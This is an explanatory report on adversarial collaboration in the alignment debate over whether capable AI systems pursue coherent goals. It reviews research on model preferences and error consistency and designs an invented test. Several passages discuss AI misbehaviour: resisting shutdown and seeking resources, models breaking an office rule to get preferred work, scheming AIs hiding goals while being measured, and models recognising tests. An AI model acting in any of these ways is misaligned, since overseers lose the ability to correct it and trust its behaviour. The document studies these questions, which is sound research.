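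Automation may reduce the work these tests require. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) assigned AI agents to defend three classic theories of how people sort things into categories. Their system wrote the competing models as programs, chose experiments likely to distinguish them, and ran the experiments on simulated data generated by one of the theories. It identified the right theory across different levels of noise, though less reliably in the hardest cases. The right theory was always among those being tested, which nobody can assume about theories of consciousness or agency. But experiments on AI models already run on computers, so alignment researchers could adopt such a system more easily than neuroscientists could.

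Revising a theory after it fails a test is normal in science, and a ban on it would have stopped physicists from solving the solar neutrino problem. Chis-Ciure suggests treating a revised theory as a successor with its own version number. Evidence for the unchanged parts would carry over, the changed parts would need a new test, and the failure would still count against the old version. For example, if Tononi's group now predicts synchrony at lower frequencies, it can draw the idea from the existing data but needs new data to confirm it.

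Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues also point out that theorists use the word "consciousness" for different things, and that they interpret data using the same concepts the data should decide between. Better record-keeping does not solve this problem. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic that adversarial collaboration can improve individual theories, even if it doesn't eliminate any. Alignment researchers who disagree about the meaning of "agent" should probably expect the same at first.

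### When no experiment can decide

Some disputes are entirely about the core. For these, *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) offers a template in which one person defends a theory, another criticises it and a neutral mediator works with both. McQueen and Müller tried it twice, exchanging roles. In the first project, McQueen defended a proposal that consciousness, as integrated information theory measures it, causes quantum systems to settle into definite states. Müller doubted that anyone could keep the proposal simple enough to test. With the physicist Ian Durham as mediator, they built the smallest example they could and found that the proposal needed surprisingly many extra terms to distinguish between experiences.

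In the second project, Müller defended his own theory, and McQueen had to write the best possible version of it under Müller's supervision before raising any objections. Ngo had set himself a similar task after his talks with Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky had not agreed to check the result.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) follows the template and defines success as one of two concessions. Either the critic concedes that the theory can answer the objection with a new and non-obvious argument, or the defender concedes that the theory needs new concepts or has to change. Either outcome must go well beyond what the two had already published. Two collaborations by the people who designed the method are little evidence that it works for others, and a small example can mislead if the difficulty appears only in larger ones. But the method doesn't require a brain scanner or a trained model.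 An experimenter who thinks a definition of agency is empty could ask its author to apply it to the simplest system that ought to count as an agent, and a mediator could record which of them had to concede.

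## A worked case on whether capable AI systems pursue coherent goals

Many agent foundations researchers expect that as AI systems become more capable, they will act more as if they were maximizing one consistent goal. Some experimenters who have measured how current models fail report scattered mistakes that serve no goal. The answer affects which failures people should prepare for. A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal will look for ways around each safeguard, while one that fails at random is more likely to cause accidents. Both sides published evidence in 2025 and 2026 and argued about it in public, so this dispute can illustrate the whole procedure, from stating the theory to designing a joint test.

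### The theory and its money pump

Yudkowsky illustrates the theory with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. The seller then offers two free swaps, first pineapple for onion and then onion for mushroom, and the diner accepts both. The diner now has mushroom again and one penny less. The seller can repeat the cycle, and a thousand rounds would cost the diner $10.

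Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson requires the victim to know in advance which trades are coming, so that ignorance can't explain the loss.

The mathematics comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who studied preferences between lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. They used four axioms, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) turns into tests for language models:

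- **Completeness:** the agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B still does so when someone mixes both with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

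An agent satisfies all four if and only if its choices maximize expected utility. This means that someone could assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. For example, a lottery with a 30 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70 percent chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3, so the agent would prefer it to a guaranteed outcome worth 2.

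Theorists combine the theorem with the money pump to argue that an agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility will throw away things it values. They say a sufficiently capable agent would not do that, so it will maximize expected utility. They usually add that such an agent will tend to seek resources and resist being shut down.

### What the theorem does not show

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the first step has no proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to expected utility, but it doesn't show that an agent that breaks them will lose anything through exploitation. The claim that it will lose something comes from money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions.

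Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't help it decide. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, since an indifferent agent would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. An agent with this gap might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley shows that, under some assumptions, this policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences. The agent can therefore avoid the money pump without maximizing expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent.

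The theorem also doesn't identify which systems will satisfy the axioms or what goals those systems will have. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that gives twitching the top score. To predict danger, a theorist also has to assume that the utility function depends on the state of the world and that training tends to produce agents that maximize such a function.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a version of the argument against Shah and other critics. A force can be weak, and other forces can oppose it, so this version is easier to believe than a claim about all capable agents. It is also easier to test, because a force towards consistency should show up as a trend. However, training would presumably remove only the inconsistencies that hurt a system's performance, and few models have faced anyone who exploits their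 inconsistencies as the pizza seller does in Yudkowsky's example.

### Evidence that preferences grow more consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this trend in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model pairs of descriptions, in both orders, and asked which outcome it preferred.

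They then tried to explain each model's choices with a single set of utilities. In their statistical model, every outcome *x* has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

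Larger models fitted this description better. Mazeika's team also checked whether the models' preferences among sets of three outcomes went in a circle, as the diner's did. A model that answered by tossing coins would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. They also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, as the theorem requires. They named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire.

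Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference OpenAI presumably did not intend.

In that study the models only stated preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. When the tasks were questions from Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). They also found preferences that nobody seems to have trained into the models. For example, models chose the shorter version of a job more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability.

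Part of the trend arises because some weaker models tend to pick whichever option comes first, which produces cycles. Without the models that did this most, the correlation for Quora questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was −0.25, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues reply that a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is true of its choices, but a model that stops favouring the first option may just have become better at reading the question.

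### Preferences that do not affect the work

Theorists worry about what systems do to get what they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that each model had consistent preferences. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4 percent of the held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would pay for some outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked that outcome high in half the prompts and low in the other half.

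Other AI models judged the entries in pairs without knowing which outcome had been on offer. They preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time, which shows that the models could do better and the judges could notice.

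Even the preferences may be less unified than they look. If a model with one noisy ranking picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that seven models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question were held fixed. In a set of moral dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

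Chawla and colleagues could often predict a model's choices better by assuming that it had several rankings and picked one at random for each answer. Predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the moral dilemmas took almost five rankings, while predicting Gemma 4 31B's took one. They suggest that a model may contain a "parliament" of perspectives. But it also took four rankings to predict DeepSeek-R1's answers about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. That question has a right answer, so the rankings need not represent competing values.

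The two findings are compatible, because a single ranking can predict most choices and still leave errors that follow a pattern. Chawla's team also tested fairly small models. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models from Meta and found intransitive choices only in versions trained as chatbots or to follow instructions. Training that makes a model more useful may also make it less consistent.

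### Evidence that failures are scattered

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would also be "supercoherent", pointing out that humans are very intelligent and often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein as senior author, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors in two:

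error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the target, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 4 has a mean squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 4 half the time and −4 half the time has the same error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues called variance divided by total error "incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

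The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts had more variance but were about as accurate. This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes the variance, because a long argument may be able to make more answers to a question plausible than a short one can.

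As Qwen3 models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions. It tended to make up a larger share on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

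Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They therefore wanted more research on badly specified training goals, which would produce consistent errors.

### The argument over one word

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reply by RobertM on LessWrong, argues that the paper's measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an incoherence score close to 1 even though it was almost never wrong, and RobertM asked why anyone should find such a score reassuring. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. Another reader pointed out that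 a perfect poker player has to vary its play at random, so the measure could count its best strategy as incoherence.

RobertM also thought the abstract had emphasised the wrong results about model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. The small networks had missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal.

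One of the paper's authors replied that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence, but still write in a caption that larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent in their errors.

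Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the sloppy parts of the post but defended the paper. He argued that RobertM had confused how often models fail with how they fail. Companies work hard to make errors rarer, he said, but make no comparable effort to control whether the remaining errors are consistent. He also thought that a powerful model with inconsistent errors would be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would not last from one run to the next.

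On this report's scale, the exchange clarified the dispute about the word. It left the two sides unmoved about superintelligence.

### How much of the dispute is about what

The participants used "coherent" for at least four properties, and researchers have measured each of them.

| What "coherent" means | What researchers measured | Result in present models |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences don't go in circles | How often three choices form a cycle | Cycles become rarer with capability |
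| One ranking explains every choice | Whether departures from it look like noise | It predicts most choices, but the departures have a pattern |
| Preferences guide action | Quality of work done for a preferred outcome | No detectable effect |
| Errors repeat from run to run | Bias and variance as shares of error | Less repetition with longer reasoning, no consistent trend with size |

Most of the apparent conflict between *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* comes from the word "coherence". *Utility Engineering* measured choices between outcomes, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measured errors on questions that mostly have correct answers. A model could rank all 500 outcomes without cyclic preferences and still make a different arithmetic mistake every time. Even error-incoherence may be too broad a category, since *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that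 it combines failures with different causes and remedies. A commenter on RobertM's post proposed "relative coherence" for how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to coordinate many actions at all. A person who crams a mathematics textbook becomes more capable but less coherent in the relative sense.

A smaller part of the dispute is about present models, and experiments can settle it. Nobody has yet shown whether models break rules to get what they prefer, or whether more capable models do so more often.

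The largest part of the disagreement is about whether the findings extend to stronger systems. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. In response to the 2023 version of the argument, a commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* had already said that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is a hot mess. In the 2026 debate, another reader argued that a data centre full of artificial geniuses would have to pursue long, complicated goals coherently to be useful, whatever today's models do.

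One commenter did connect the two levels. Many theorists share Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations better than its intended goals will. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this belief, though the commenter called that evidence extremely weak. RobertM answered that a scheming AI could look incoherent and friendly for as long as people were measuring it. Still, a possible crux in this exchange is whether unintended behaviour becomes more goal-like as models improve.

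### A joint test, as an illustration

Nobody has run the following test, and all its numbers are invented. It is based on Soares's image of a plan as a beam of light that finds its way around obstacles. A model with a goal should break different rules in different situations to reach the same end, whereas a model whose failures are scattered should break rules about equally often whatever the result.

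The researchers first find out which kinds of work each model prefers, using choices like those in Wang's study. They then put the model in a simulated office with a queue of tedious jobs and an instruction not to swap them. Each run leaves open one of ten ways to break the rule, such as reassigning a ticket or editing a schedule. Breaking the rule gets the model work it prefers in half the runs, and work it ranks no higher than its current job in the other half.

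Let *g* be the rate of rule-breaking when it leads to preferred work and *n* the rate when it doesn't. The goal share, (*g* − *n*)/*g*, is the proportion of violations in the first group that the preference explains. Suppose a weak model has rates of 20 and 16 percent, and a strong one has rates of 5 and 1 percent. The goal share rises from 20 to 80 percent, even though the strong model breaks rules far less often. The researchers would also publish the rates, because RobertM's objection to reporting a ratio alone applies here too.

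Experimenters could accept this measure because a program can score it without anyone guessing at a model's intentions, and theorists could accept it because it concerns the model's goals rather than whether it repeats its answers. Testing six models, with 2,000 runs of each of the two kinds per model, takes 24,000 runs. The strong model in the example would break the rule about 100 times in one group and 20 in the other, enough to estimate its goal share to within about ten percentage points.

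The prediction depends on several auxiliary hypotheses:

- The preferences that models show in choices are ones they would act on. Zhou and Ackerman's result is a reason for doubt.
- The models don't recognise the office as a test.
- Companies haven't trained the stronger models specifically against this kind of rule-breaking.
- The score used to rank the models by capability tracks their ability to plan.

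The team can check some of these. It can secretly train one model to seek a certain kind of work. If that model doesn't get a high goal share, the test doesn't work. The team can also repeat the runs with wording copied from real use, to see whether the models behave differently when the office looks less like a test.

Before the runs, both sides agree that a change of at least 20 points between the weakest and strongest models counts as a rise or a fall. The theorist thinks there is a 60 percent chance that present models are advanced enough for the theory to apply. If they are, the theorist puts the chance of a rise at 80 percent, no clear change at 15 percent and a fall at 5 percent. If they aren't, the theorist uses the experimenter's probabilities. The theorist's column below is the weighted average of the two cases.

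| Change in goal share with capability | Theorist (invented) | Experimenter (invented) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 56% | 20% | 2.8 for the theorist |
| No clear change | 29% | 50% | 1.7 for the experimenter |
| Falls | 15% | 30% | 2 for the experimenter |

An observer who began undecided would be 74 percent confident in the theorist's view after a rise, and 67 percent confident in the experimenter's view after a fall. One such test could narrow the dispute but not settle it.

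### What each side would have to concede

Both sides would sign a second table before the first run.

| Result | The theorist concedes | The experimenter concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | The result concerns mild preferences in present models and doesn't confirm the four axioms | Scattered errors on benchmarks are a poor guide to how models break rules |
| No clear change | Rarer preference cycles are not a sign that models increasingly act on goals | Rule-breaking isn't becoming more scattered either |
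| Falls | The theory needs a reason why the trend would reverse in stronger systems | The trend may not continue beyond the models tested |

If the goal share doesn't rise, the theorist could still reasonably say present models are too weak, but only to the extent already allowed for in the 60 percent. The theorist could also say the experiment tested for the wrong goal. A model may care little about avoiding tedious work but still care about finishing its assigned task by any means, which companies do train for. This objection is fair and leads to a new experiment in which breaking a rule helps the model finish the task. Sohl-Dickstein might even agree with the theorist's prediction for that experiment, since he makes an exception for goals that training rewards directly. If the theorist instead objects that a scheming model would hide its goal from any test, the theorist has to say what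 evidence, perhaps from inside the network, would reveal it.

After a rise, the experimenter could also point out that most failures on long tasks are still scattered, and that swapping a dull job for a pleasant one is far from seizing power. Both points would be correct, but they would not save the claim that capable models are unlikely to pursue unintended goals consistently, because the test would have shown them doing so on a small scale.

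Some theorists should decline the test. The reader who wrote about the data centre of geniuses said that how and when coherence appears in present systems was not a crux. Someone with that view gives the test almost no chance of being relevant, so the theorist's column would nearly match the experimenter's and every Bayes factor would be about 1. The experimenter would do better to ask that theorist which future system would count, and what the theorist expects it to do that today's models don't.
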